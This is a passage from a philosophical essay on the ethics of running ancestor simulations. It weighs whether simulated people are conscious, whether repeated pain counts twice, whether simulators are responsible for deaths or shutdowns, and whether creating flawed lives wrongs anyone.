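Eric would have no reason to simulate the fourteenth century, but someone who wanted to bring back its dead might. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that computers in the far future would bring back everyone who has ever lived by simulating them. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* proposes that an AI far more capable than any human would collect DNA, letters, photographs, internet archives, living people's memories and whatever archaeologists could find, and use them to simulate all of humanity as closely as possible.

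Alexey Turchin works on life extension and takes some of his ideas from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who believed that humanity should raise its dead. In a 2019 talk with the same title, Turchin described death as a loss of information, especially the pattern of connections in the brain, so that re-creating the pattern would bring the person back. Once the simulated people had lived through their history, the AI would move each of them to a personal afterlife that matched their expectations.

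Under this plan, the simulators have a reason to include the pain, because it helped form the people they want to recover. Their motive is also far better than Searle's "socially useless curiosity". *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses a feeling many people would share, that it would be good to offer a second chance to someone whose life was cut short by murder or disease, or was mostly suffering.

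Resurrection also helps answer Rawls's complaint. Suppose one of the four people whose simulated lives are worth −6 then has a long and happy afterlife worth 600. Her existence as a whole is worth 594 to her, and the pleasure that outweighs her pain is her own rather than somebody else's.

She will receive the second part only if the simulators keep the simulation running. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) concludes that most of the likeliest kinds of simulation would probably end within a few hundred years, or sooner, but makes an exception for those meant to resurrect people. The exception is plausible as long as the makers stick to their purpose, but they could still run out of money or lose a war. If the simulation stopped in 1349, its plague victims would have suffered without receiving an afterlife.

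### Searle's doubts

Searle's reader Toby proposed a milder version of this idea in the comments on Utopia or Dystopia. He suggested that if a simulation preserved the experiences of everyone who died in it, they would in a sense not be dead. He thought the suffering would not be unethical if all the information survived, though he called the idea fanciful and doubted that it was happening.

Searle replied that this sounded like Tipler, with whom he had once had some sympathy but about whom he was now deeply sceptical. He thought Toby was trying to reach the personal immortality of traditional religion on materialist assumptions, and that this raised the same difficulties as religion without offering its community or ethics. For example, he asked why simulators who preserved human minds would not also preserve those of earlier hominids, great apes and dolphins, and what they would keep of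 a baby who died a few days after birth. He also warned Toby against building an elaborate argument for something he wanted to be true. Searle said he looked for meaning in the present, which neither his own death nor the end of the universe could take away.

Searle was answering a proposal to preserve the dead, and his questions apply differently to a proposal to compensate the dead for their suffering. A perfect record of a baby's three days of life would be worth very little to the baby, but simulators who could restore the baby could also let it grow up. His question about animals becomes harder. If the simulators owe something to everyone who suffered for the sake of their history, they may also owe it to the cavalry horses and the laboratory dogs, provided these were conscious too.

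His warning about wishful thinking applies particularly to the claim that the dead would return. Hardly any medieval peasant left even a name, let alone a record of the connections in her brain. Simulators would have to guess nearly everything about her, and the woman they made would probably be a new person with a similar life. If so, this new person would suffer through a famine without any benefit to the original peasant.

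The newcomer could still have her afterlife, and it would compensate her for the simulated famine, because she is the person who went through it. So a simulation might compensate everyone who suffered in it without bringing back any of the dead. But then the simulators could no longer say they had caused the famine to rescue her.

### What repayment can and cannot make right

Leaving someone better off does not always justify harming them. A surgeon hurts a patient because there is no other way to cure him. Suppose instead that an arsonist burns down his neighbour's house and then builds him a better one. The neighbour may end up pleased, and the new house compensates for the wrong, but the fire was still wrong because the neighbour was entitled to keep the old house and the arsonist could have built the new one without burning it down.

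The makers of a resurrection simulation are more like the surgeon only if the pain is necessary. If the only way to rebuild a person's mind is to run the life that formed it, they have a serious case. If they could work out the finished mind from the records, or give people memories of the worst days without making them live through those days, that case fails, and a happy afterlife would not justify putting people through the famine.

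A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. An emergency can excuse her from asking, but recreating the dead in a simulation is not urgent. Some of them would surely accept another life of hardship in return for a thousand good years, while others would refuse to go through a concentration camp again for any reward. The simulators could ask them afterwards, but someone who has been happy for several centuries may not be able to consent on behalf of the prisoner she once was.

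There may also be suffering that no later happiness can make acceptable. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses to accept a future harmony if it requires the torture of even one child. On the total view, a large enough good outweighs any finite pain, but a larger good doesn't meet Ivan's objection, because he rejects allowing the child's torture in exchange for any good.

Even so, repayment can make a terrible life worth having on the whole for the person who lives it, and it can give a child who died at two the years she missed. It also affects how we should judge the simulators. A mother who ran the simulation because she knew no other way to get her dead son back, and who kept his afterlife running, would be hard to call evil even if she was wrong to do it. A historian who wanted to watch the Black Death, and added an afterlife to ease his conscience, would be much more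 like the arsonist.

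## Whether a simulation adds any suffering to the world

Searle's charge assumes that running an ancestor simulation adds pain to the world. Some people deny this, saying that simulated people would feel nothing, that their suffering exists whether or not anybody runs the program, or that repeating an old pain does not create a new one.

### Video game characters and simulated storms

James Cross, commenting on Utopia or Dystopia, compared simulated people to video game characters but granted that they could experience suffering. That concession defeats his comparison, because calling them unreal does not reduce their suffering. Searle could answer that it matters only whether a character "can actually FEEL". A better version of Cross's objection is that simulated people would experience nothing, whatever their programmers intended.

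People who think a simulation adds no suffering usually point out that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, list the standard examples: a simulated hurricane produces no wind, and a simulated stomach digests no food. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives a reason to think the same is true of consciousness. A storm consists of pressure differences, rising air and moving moisture, and a computer that models the storm contains none of these. On this account, a computation exists only for an observer who interprets the machine's physical states as symbols, whereas consciousness needs the right physical process, which need not be biological.

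But simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. So the examples don't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes much the same point using photosynthesis. A simulated leaf makes no glucose, because a graphics chip lacks the chemistry of a chloroplast, but consciousness may or may not depend on chemistry.

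Kanai and Ma think that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name what it lacks. They agree that a weather model represents a storm only because people read its numbers as temperatures and pressures. But they require a simulated brain's states to make a real difference to how the machine behaves, and its inner parts to respond to disturbances as the parts of a brain would. A table that listed the person's response to every possible input would fail this test. If consciousness depends on this internal organisation, a machine organised this way is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that present computers have this organisation.

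### Neurons, life and hardware

Functionalists think something is a pain because of the part it plays in a system, such as being caused by injury and making people cry out and pull away. One of their main arguments is about gradually replacing a brain, which Chalmers (2014) mentions in *Mind Uploading* as one way people might eventually give up their biological brains.

Suppose a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send the same signals. She has a toothache and keeps complaining about it throughout, because the chips send the same signals to her mouth as the neurons did. If silicon cannot support experience, either the toothache vanishes when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron, or it fades while she sincerely insists that it hurts as much as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and thinks the toothache would most likely stay.

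The argument works only if a chip can do everything a neuron does that matters for consciousness. Biological naturalists doubt this, because they think consciousness depends on being alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) compares his view with two similar ones. Seth emphasises that living things maintain themselves, Buonomano emphasises that their activity is continuous and happens in real time, and Milinković and Aru emphasise that they compute in a way that relies on biological materials. The simulators could give their simulated people a simulated metabolism, but a biological naturalist would say it was no more a real metabolism than the simulated storm was a real storm. Seth is nevertheless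 open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

Integrated information theory gives a different reason to doubt that simulated people would suffer. It says that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, not on the program the system runs. Kanai and Ma report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, if the theory is true, an ordinary computer could imitate another system perfectly without having the same experiences. A machine with different wiring might have them, so on this theory whether the simulated people felt pain would depend on the hardware the simulators chose.

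None of these theories has won general acceptance, and Searle does not need to choose between them. He writes about worlds that contain "fully conscious human beings", so he grants that the simulators have made some. If Seth is right, nobody could use an ordinary computer to do what Searle condemns, and people now alive could stop worrying that they were in such a simulation. Searle's reader Toby pointed out that if simulations can't be conscious, people are either not simulated or not conscious.

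### Simulators who are unsure

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* notes that it is unclear how, or even whether, anyone could know that simulated people were conscious. Asking them wouldn't help, because a program that reproduced human behaviour would produce the same complaints about toothache whether or not anyone felt pain.

A demolition worker who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a family is asleep in a house shouldn't knock it down just because it is probably empty. Similarly, if simulators plan a history with ten billion days of severe pain and think there is a one in ten chance that its inhabitants can feel, the expected amount of pain is one billion days. Idle curiosity is a poor reason to accept that much expected pain. The simulators' doubt might matter if the simulation had an important purpose, such as preventing a war, because it would lower the expected suffering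 without lowering the benefit to the outside world.

The simulators would also have to discount the inhabitants' happiness by the same amount. On the total view, a simulation that would contain more good than bad if its inhabitants were conscious is still worth running when the chance that they are conscious is one in ten, although its expected value is only a tenth as large. Doubt about consciousness brings a simulation's expected value closer to zero but does not change whether it is positive or negative.

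### Müller's closed simulations

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller argues that running some simulations does no harm even if the people in them suffer. His argument comes from a theory of physics that starts with the observer instead of the world. He defines an observer as her present state, which includes everything in her memory, conscious or not, and everything she is perceiving now. He represents this state as a string of zeros and ones. In his theory, every such string exists as a mathematical structure, much as the number 17 does, so nobody can create or destroy an observer.

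People can still affect what an observer is likely to experience next. Müller writes P(*y*|*x*) for the chance that an observer in state *x* will next be in state *y*. He postulates that this chance depends only on the information in *x*, not on how many copies of the observer exist or what they are made of. Roughly, *y* is likely if an ideal reasoner who knew everything in *x* and preferred simple explanations would predict it. For example, someone who remembers thousands of sunrises will probably see another, because a simple rule explains them all. Müller proves that, in the long run, observers in his theory will seem to live in an external world with simple laws.

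He then imagines a simulated guinea pig called Alice. In state *x* she is happily eating cabbage, and the program is about to put her into state *y*, a painful medical procedure. The chance that the program makes this change, P<sub>sim</sub>(*y*|*x*), is high. But the chance that matters to Alice is P(*y*|*x*), her own chance of feeling the pain. Müller thinks running the program is acceptable if this chance is tiny despite what the program shows, or if it is large but would have been equally large had nobody run the program.

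*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) argues that a closed simulation, which runs without any data from outside, is more like a movie than a zoo. While the state of a simulated person, Alice, is still very simple, it contains too little information to pick out the simulated world, and her chances of having one experience or another next need not follow the program. After she has lived there long enough, they do follow it, because the simulated world has become the best explanation of her memories. But Müller argues that this is a mathematical fact, which would hold even if nobody had built the computer. Running the program therefore "merely displays the world which is simulated". He compares it to watching a documentary about a war, which does not hurt the soldiers in it.

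If the programmers interfere or talk to Alice, however, they become part of the best explanation of what she experiences. Their choices then affect what she is likely to experience, so torturing her is a real "mind crime". Müller advises people not to talk to their simulations, but to be nice to them if they do.

One objection is that this view would excuse a torturer. Suppose a sadist runs a closed simulation, one that nothing outside can affect, in which a million people burn for a thousand years. Müller accepts that running a closed torture simulation is "ethically unproblematic". Most people would be surer that the sadist had done something terrible than they could be of any theory that cleared him. The comparison with watching a war documentary doesn't help much, because the people who made the war hurt the soldiers and the viewer did not, whereas the sadist chose the fire himself. Müller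 has to answer that the burning people already existed in the mathematics.

If so, the happy people already existed too. Someone who ran a closed simulation full of excellent lives wouldn't benefit its inhabitants, for the same reason that the sadist didn't harm his. So a simulator who relies on Müller's argument can't also defend the simulation by pointing to the happiness in it.

Müller's argument also assumes, without proof, that observers are their information, that every such observer exists mathematically, and that the rules of ideal prediction govern what happens to them. He admits that the theory is incomplete. Its current mathematical version does not allow observers to forget anything, for example, and he is working on a better one. In the 2025 paper, he returns to a dying patient who wants to know whether he will wake up in a simulation, and answers "under the unlikely assumption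 that algorithmic idealism is true". It would be reckless to run a simulation full of agony based on an assumption that even its author calls unlikely.

Many ancestor simulations would probably not count as closed. Müller says that a closed simulation accepts no data from the external world, and that even its random numbers must not contain information about it. Simulators who wanted something like real history would have to put a lot of information about the real past into the program. They might also want to erase the memory of an inhabitant who notices a flaw, as Bostrom imagines. If they did this themselves instead of leaving it to the program, they would open the simulation, and Müller's excuse would no longer apply.

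### Copies of the same pain

Someone can believe that simulated people suffer and still doubt that an exact rerun adds any suffering. The answer depends on whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would not create more pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

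Bostrom also argues from cosmology. The universe may well be infinite, and in an infinite universe chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If identical brain states shared one experience, every possible pain would already exist, and nobody could cause any. Even whether a woman created a painful experience by pricking her finger would depend on whether the same brain state had occurred in a distant galaxy or millions of years ago. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that people can affect which experiences exist.

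Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends the opposing view. He imagines that you and your exact duplicate lie unconscious while somebody exchanges your bodies bit by bit. By the end you seem to have changed places, though not at any single step. Zuboff concludes that one person had both bodies all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two identical streams of experience the whole time, however we describe who moved where.

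The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether a repeated life would be worth as much as a new one. In his example, Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying, and doctors can scan their brains and let them live on inside a sealed computer. The doctors could run Alice's life *N* times or the lives of *N* different people once each. If each life has value *V*, both choices are worth *NV*, and copying Alice is probably cheaper because she needs only one scan. Yet many people would rather save the *N* different people.

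Kent names two views that would explain this preference. According to replication futility, running Alice's life again adds no value. According to replication inferiority, it adds some value, but less than a new life would. Kent finds inferiority hard to resist. He says he might be happy to hear that he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but would feel little further gratitude if someone promised to run the same year again on other computers.

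Someone can accept either of Kent's views and still think that each copy has its own experiences. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* drew the same distinction by asking whether people who see little value in copies believe in Unification or think that two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one.

Suppose a soldier spent one day of 1916 in severe pain, and simulators rerun that day exactly 1,000 times. For replication inferiority, suppose also that each repeat counts half as much as the one before, though Kent does not propose a particular rate.

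| View | Days of pain that anyone feels | Days that count morally |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication, with every day counting in full | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Duplication with replication inferiority | 1,001 | just under 2 |
| Duplication with replication futility | 1,001 | 1 |
| Unification | 1 | 1 |

Kent's reasons concern lives worth living and don't carry over well to pain. He thinks a universe with a billion different people is more interesting than one with a billion identical Alices. That may be a reason to prefer variety in good lives, but it is no reason to think torture is less bad when it is repeated. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none. In the soldier's case, a concern for justice would make the reruns worse, since the same man would bear all 1,001 days. Because the soldier would not remember the earlier runs, the last day would hurt him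 as much as the first.

### Why an exact rerun is so hard to make

Even if exact reruns added no suffering, few ancestor simulations would be exact reruns. Bostrom's simulated minds remain identical only if they run the same program from the same starting state, in identical virtual surroundings and on deterministic computers. Kent's copies of Alice also need the same list of random numbers, so that chance events turn out the same way. To rerun the soldier's day, the simulators would need a complete record of his brain and of everything that affected him. They would lack that record, just as they would for a medieval peasant. They would have to invent most of his mind, including his childhood memories, so the man suffering in the simulation would be a new person.

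Kent thinks near-copies should count almost like exact ones. If a second run of Alice's life differed only in that a patch of colour briefly looked slightly different, with no later effects, it would be odd for that run to have much more value than an exact copy. So the simulators could perhaps ignore a few small glitches, but an invented childhood is a much bigger difference. Kent also warns against applying the idea to people who merely seem alike. He thinks it may well be wise to treat any two people now living as too different for it to apply.

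Many simulators would not want an exact rerun. Searle expected them to ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently. If they let the Confederacy win at Gettysburg, millions of simulated people would have experiences that nobody had in the original history.

The simulators could repeat their simulation by starting the same program again. Suppose it contains a million invented people, each of whom has one day of severe pain, and the simulators run it 1,000 times. Under Duplication, that makes a billion days of pain. Under Unification, it makes only a million, but all of those are new, because nobody had lived them before the first run. The simulators would learn nothing from the other 999 runs, since each would turn out exactly like the first.

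A simulator could still argue that even the invented people have exact doubles somewhere in an infinite universe, so under Unification none of their pain is new. But the same argument would apply to the pain of anyone he assaulted outside the simulation.

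## Whether the simulators cause the deaths

Searle gave death more weight than any other evil in a simulated history, and a complete run would contain billions of deaths. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, when just under 8 billion were alive, so about 109 billion had died. The figure is rough because demographic data are missing for more than 99% of human existence. The Bureau's demographers start with two people in 190,000 BCE, assume steady growth between a few benchmark dates and apply a guessed birth rate to each period. They think the result is more likely to be too low than too high.

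Nearly half of the dead were children. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about half of all children died before the age of 15 in societies as different as ancient Rome, medieval Japan and imperial China, and about 27% died in their first year. If half of everyone born before 1850 died in childhood, a little over 50 billion children died, including some 27 billion babies. The true share may be higher, because people often kept no record of an infant's death and small bones decay quickly.

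Simulators could start later. The Bureau's figures give these rough totals, in billions, for three simulations that all stop in 2022:

| The simulation starts in | People who live in it | Deaths before it stops | People alive when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 BCE | 117.0 | 109.1 | 8.0 |
| 1 CE | 62.3 | 54.3 | 8.0 |
| 1850 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 |

If the simulators then switch the computer off for good, the people in the last column die as well. In the simulation that starts in 1850, switching it off would end nearly as many lives as wars, epidemics and old age did in the preceding 172 years. But dying of typhus in the simulated history is very different from vanishing when somebody cuts the power, and the simulators' part in the two deaths differs too.

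### Four ways for a simulated life to end

Suppose a simulated woman dies of typhus at 30. She spends two weeks in a fever, her family buries her, and the program stops computing her mind. She loses the years she would otherwise have had. The simulators are also responsible for her family's grief.

If the simulators shut the whole simulation down instead, she loses those years without falling ill, and there is no funeral. But most people also want things that can happen after they die, such as their children growing up or their town surviving the winter. These wishes can usually still come true after a death from typhus, but a shutdown prevents them from coming true for anyone.

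The simulators might also stop the program but save its exact state. If they restart it a thousand years later, the woman finishes her sentence and notices nothing. She is better off than a patient who wakes from a long coma, because her friends have not aged without her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), last revised in July 2026, argues that living things in a similar condition, such as frozen embryos and dried-out water bears, are still alive because they have kept the capacity to carry on their vital activities. On this account, a creature dies when it loses that capacity, so warming a frozen embryo revives it but does not bring it back from the dead.

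By analogy, a paused person would die only when the simulators erased the saved file or let it decay. If they left her paused for ever, they could correctly say that they had not killed her, but she would lose exactly what she would have lost in a shutdown. Similarly, someone who froze his neighbour and never thawed him would have taken the rest of the man's life, whether or not a doctor declared him dead.

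Finally, the simulators might run two copies of the woman and delete one. If the copies are still in exactly the same state, the deletion ends no stream of experience under Unification. Under Duplication, it ends one stream, but somebody with all the same memories and plans carries on. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as her memories and character do, so they could regard the deletion as no worse than forgetting the last few minutes. That becomes harder to believe as the copies' lives diverge. After twenty years, the deleted woman may have a husband and children the other has never met, so her death is much like anyone else's.

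Rewinding the program can have a similar effect. Going back a few seconds to hide a flaw erases only those seconds of everyone's lives, but if the simulators went back fifty years and let events take a different course, everyone under fifty would disappear.

A simulated person may not be alive in the biological sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a living thing is made of parts that take in and discard material under the control of information some of them carry, and a running program has no such parts. An earlier edition of the article described HAL 1.01, an imaginary machine with nearly all the psychological attributes of a person, and remarked that anyone puzzled about whether it was alive would be equally puzzled about its death. We can answer the moral question without settling this. Someone who could think and make plans no longer can, and her loss is the same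 whether or not biologists would have called her alive.

### Is death bad for the person who dies?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who died in 270 BCE, thought that death is not bad for the person who dies. He held that only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for a person, and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Being dead is not an experience, so on his view it isn't bad in itself. A thing can also be bad because of what it leads to, as a fall is when it breaks someone's arm. But a dead person no longer exists, so her death cannot lead to any experiences for her, and it isn't bad for her in this way either.

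Epicurus's argument applies to being dead but not to dying. Two weeks of typhus are bad by his own standard, so even if he was right about death, most of the pain in an ancestor simulation would still count against its makers. Someone can also deny that only experiences matter. If it is bad for a mother when her wish to see her children safe is not fulfilled, it may be bad for her even if she never finds out.

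In the most influential reply, the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970 that something can be bad for a person because it deprives her of good things. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of sedation. It is good for a patient who would otherwise feel the pain of surgery but bad for someone who sleeps through a joyful occasion, although neither feels anything while unconscious.

Later writers developed this into the deprivation account, which holds that a death is bad for someone to the extent that her life as a whole would have gone better had she not died then. Suppose each year of the typhus victim's life is worth 1 to her, and that she would have lived to 65 without the disease. Because she died at 30, her life is worth 30 instead of 65, so her loss is 35. A prisoner with only torture ahead of him may lose nothing by dying, and his death may even be good for him.

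She would not have had her thirty years without the simulator, and that counts in favour of having created her. But it does not make her death less bad for her, because the deprivation account compares dying at 30 with surviving the typhus, not with never having lived. It also does not give the simulator a right to end her life, just as a surgeon who saves a man's life has no right to kill him ten years later on the ground that he owed the surgeon those years.

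The two accounts disagree most about a shutdown. An Epicurean can condemn ordinary murder for the fear and grief it causes, but a sudden shutdown causes neither. If being dead is bad for nobody, ending eight billion lives in an instant would harm none of the victims. On the deprivation account, the shutdown would be among the worst things anyone could do. Most people would say it is wrong to painlessly kill a sleeping hermit with no friends, and they are already assuming that a painless death can be a great loss.

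Chalmers gives another case that counts against Epicurus. In *Reality+*, he imagines a "philosophical Vulcan", named after Mr Spock of *Star Trek*. It is conscious and may want to advance science or raise a family, but it never feels pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, even if the Vulcan did not mind whether it lived. If he is right, simulators who had removed all pleasure and pain from their world would still not be free to switch it off.

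### When something else would have killed them anyway

The deprivation account has its own difficulty. McMahan (1988) points out in *Death and the Value of Life* that it gives strange results when other causes would soon have killed the person anyway. For example, a bullet might kill a soldier one minute before a shell lands in his trench. Without the bullet he would have lived only one more minute, so the bullet seems to have deprived him of almost nothing. The same seems true of the shell, since he was already dead when it landed, yet he has lost about fifty years of life.

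In a simulation that has to match the historical record, the simulators must make sure that everyone dies on the recorded date. If a corporal is recorded as having died on 1 July 1916 and the bullet misses him, they will rewind the scene or send another bullet. A first bullet that hits him therefore deprives him of only a few minutes. It is more sensible to compare his death with the life he would have had if the simulators had not insisted on the date, which is perhaps another fifty years. A German machine-gunner and the simulators' decision both explain his death, but only the decision accounts for the whole loss.

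The size of the loss also depends on what the simulators could have given the victim instead. A woman dying of typhus in actual history could have hoped for another 35 years at most, but simulators who can switch off ageing could have given a simulated woman thousands. Her death would therefore deprive her of thousands of years. That seems odd, since nobody thinks an ordinary woman of 90 suffers a catastrophe by not living to 900. The difference is that somebody decided to deny the simulated woman such a long life, which was never possible for the ordinary woman.

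### Why nobody calls parents killers

All parents know that their children will die. If people are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they do, parents seem to be responsible for their children's deaths. Readers of the website AskPhilosophers have asked about this puzzle at least twice.

In one reply, Brink (2008) rejects the principle. He says people can foresee that a man of bad character will cheat them if they agree on fair rules, but his cheating is not their fault. Similarly, he argues, a child drowns because it fell into the river, could not swim and was too weak for the current. At most, the parents caused the child to be mortal, not to die at a particular time and in a particular way. Brink isn't sure even this is right, but adds that if parents are responsible for their children's mortality, "that doesn't sound so monstrous".

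Stairs (2011) also thinks it bizarre to hold parents responsible for a child's death merely because they had the child, though he is less sure why. He suggests that the connection between having the child and its death may be too remote, that the death has nothing to do with what the parents intended, and that having children is often good overall. He treats the principle about foreseeable results as a rule of thumb with exceptions. But he holds parents responsible if they let a child starve, fail to get it medical care, or leave a two-year-old by a swimming pool while they watch television.

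Anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to have children, would accept the puzzling conclusion and condemn both parents and simulators. One of their arguments, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that procreation necessarily creates victims. Anyone who thinks that parents do nothing wrong needs to work out whether the same reasons excuse simulators.

Brink's distinction between mortality and a particular death fits a broader point about how people judge causes. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal connection sensitive if fairly small changes in the circumstances would have broken it. If Suzy shatters a bottle by throwing a rock at it, the connection is insensitive, because the bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown a second later or worn a different blouse. Everyone agrees that she broke it. In another case, Billy has promised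 to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, and his rock breaks the bottle. People hesitate to say that her scratch broke the bottle, even though it would not have broken without the scratch, because the connection depends on Billy's being there and keeping his promise.

The connection between a child's conception and its drowning at nine is extremely sensitive. A drier spring, a swimming lesson or a cold that kept the child indoors would have broken it. The connection is much less sensitive in an ancestor simulation that follows the record. Once the simulators have written a program in which a certain girl drowns in 1871, she drowns whenever anyone runs it, whatever happens outside the simulation. Woodward describes how people judge causes, not whom they should blame, and he allows that a sensitive connection may still be a cause. Even so, his distinction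 suggests that Brink's excuse weakens as the simulators fix more details. Simulators who set up a world and let it run are in something like the parents' position towards any one death, unlike those who work from a list of dates.

Mortality is different because a child will die whatever else happens to it. The connection between its conception and its eventual death is hardly sensitive to circumstances, so sensitivity can't explain why people don't call parents killers. The most likely reason is that parents cannot have a child who will never die.

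### What simulators could do and parents cannot

Unlike parents, a simulator can create people who do not age or die. Ageing and typhus happen in a simulation because somebody included them in the program. In the story by Schwitzgebel and Bakker, the maker rules out death and decay on his islands with no apparent difficulty.

Including causes of death in a simulation is not quite the same as killing the people in it. Suppose a company sells cars without brakes, although adding them would cost it nothing. When a customer drives into a wall, the company hasn't murdered him, and bends in the road and his own speed played a part. But the company is responsible for a great many deaths because it could easily have made the cars safe, and it can't excuse itself by saying that all cars crash eventually. The makers of an ancestor simulation are in the same position, except that they can say an accurate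 history needs mortal people.

That excuse is weaker for death than for pain. A historian watching the Black Death needs people to fall ill, villages to bury them and survivors to earn higher wages, but does not need the victims' minds to stop. When a victim died, the simulators could leave her body in the bed and move her mind to another part of the computer, and the history would continue unchanged. They would not have to guess at her memories, as they would with a real medieval peasant, because her complete mind would already be in the computer.

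Whether she would then have died depends on what a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes animalists, who think that people are human animals and die when the animal does. Others think that people are minds, or that they last as long as their psychological features do. On either of the last two views, the woman would still be alive somewhere else, and the 109 billion deaths would only be apparent. Her family would still grieve, because they believe she is dead, and the simulators would still be deceiving them.

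Moving everyone would need more computing power, because by 2022 the simulators would be running 117 billion minds instead of 8 billion. For a civilisation with Bostrom's planet-sized computer, the increase would be negligible. Simulators with less computing power could store each mind and run it later. This pause would do the person very little harm, as long as the simulators did eventually run the mind.

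So whenever a simulated person is dying, the simulators are more like the parents in Stairs's examples than like parents in general. They know that the person is about to die, they can easily save her, and she is in danger because of them. Philosophers disagree about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing, but the moral difference is usually smallest in cases like this. A father who watches his two-year-old drown when he could reach into the pool is still to blame, even though the water killed the child.

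All this applies only if the simulators can intervene. If they cannot, they are to blame only for starting a program in which so many people die.

### Banks's Simming Problem

If the simulators shut down the program, they cause the deaths of everyone in it rather than just allowing them. The novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about this in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), where he called it the Simming Problem.

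In the novel, advanced societies simulate the future before making any large decision. Equations are good enough for most purposes, such as predicting public opinion, but occasionally a society gets useful answers only by modelling individuals in so much detail that they hope, suffer and love like the people they represent. If the originals have rights, so do faithful copies, and the most basic right is the right to life. The simulators therefore cannot turn the program off when they have their answer. *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* (Nexon 2012) quotes the narrator as saying that doing so "amounted to genocide".

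Shutting down a simulation of conscious people to free up the computer would be better described as mass killing than as genocide, though it would still be very bad. In law, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and a simulator who only wants the computer back doesn't have that intent.

A small minority of Banks's societies create whole galaxies of living beings and wipe them out when they have finished, sometimes for fun. Others think a shutdown does not matter if it is instant and comes without warning, since the victims were nothing before and are nothing again. This is roughly Epicurus's view. Most of the societies are uncomfortable with it, and either avoid simulating conscious people or do so only if they mean to leave the program running indefinitely. Nexon notes that Caconym, one of the novel's superintelligent machines, uses another machine's simulation to argue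 that even the least significant simulated life is important, but later aborts that simulation.

The duty to keep the machine on is heavy because it does not shrink over time, as parents' duties do when a child grows up. Simulated people have children of their own, so a shutdown at any date would kill somebody. This is still true if the simulators wait until the simulated history reaches the present, as the last column of the table shows. Simulators who wanted to stop without killing anyone could prevent new births and let the last generation grow old, though that generation would grow old in a bleak world. They could also move everyone into a simulation that needed less computing power, or accept that they now owe the inhabitants the electricity to keep the simulation running.

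The strength of that claim would depend on what else needed the power. If keeping the simulation on would cut power to a hospital outside, the simulators would have to weigh the simulated people against the patients, and on Chalmers's view each simulated person would count as much as each patient. If they only wanted the computer for another simulation, they would have no such excuse. They would also be to blame if they had started with enough money for forty years and no plan for funding the simulation after that. When the money ran out, they should at least save the program's state before cutting the power, because somebody might be able to restart it.

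## Whether people are wronged by being created into such lives

It is hard to say whom simulators wrong by starting a painful simulation, because before it starts there is nobody to take anything from. Many people still feel that the simulators wrong somebody. Switching off a running simulation is different because it takes years of life from people who already exist.

Suppose some simulators have room on their computer for one world of 1,000 people. They can run a painful history, in which each person has a life worth +20 (60 units of good minus 40 of suffering), or a painless world, in which 1,000 different people have lives worth +80 each. Both take the same resources to run, and the simulators choose the painful history because they find it more interesting.

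One inhabitant of the painful history is a weaver called Agnes. She has bad teeth and has buried two children, but on the whole she is glad to be alive. If the simulators had run the painless world instead, neither Agnes nor the other 999 people would have existed, so nobody in the painful history is worse off than she would otherwise have been. The people of the painless world never exist, so they have no complaint either.

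This is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying who is wronged by an act without which the supposed victim would never have existed. Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made it well known in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* (2009) describes it as a clash between three beliefs:

1. An act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody who exists or will exist.
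2. If a person could not have existed without a certain act, and her life is flawed but worth having, the act does not make things worse for her.
3. Some acts of this kind are wrong all the same.

At least one of these beliefs must be false, and philosophers still disagree about which. In a 2024 revision of the entry, Roberts counts the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

In one of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. If she waited several years, her child would have a better start in life, but it would grow from a different egg and so would be a different person. In another example, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The policy also affects when people conceive, so the people living in the worse centuries would almost certainly not have existed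 if the community had conserved its resources. Similarly, if simulators load one program instead of another, everyone in the simulation will be a different person.

### Denying that the choice is wrong

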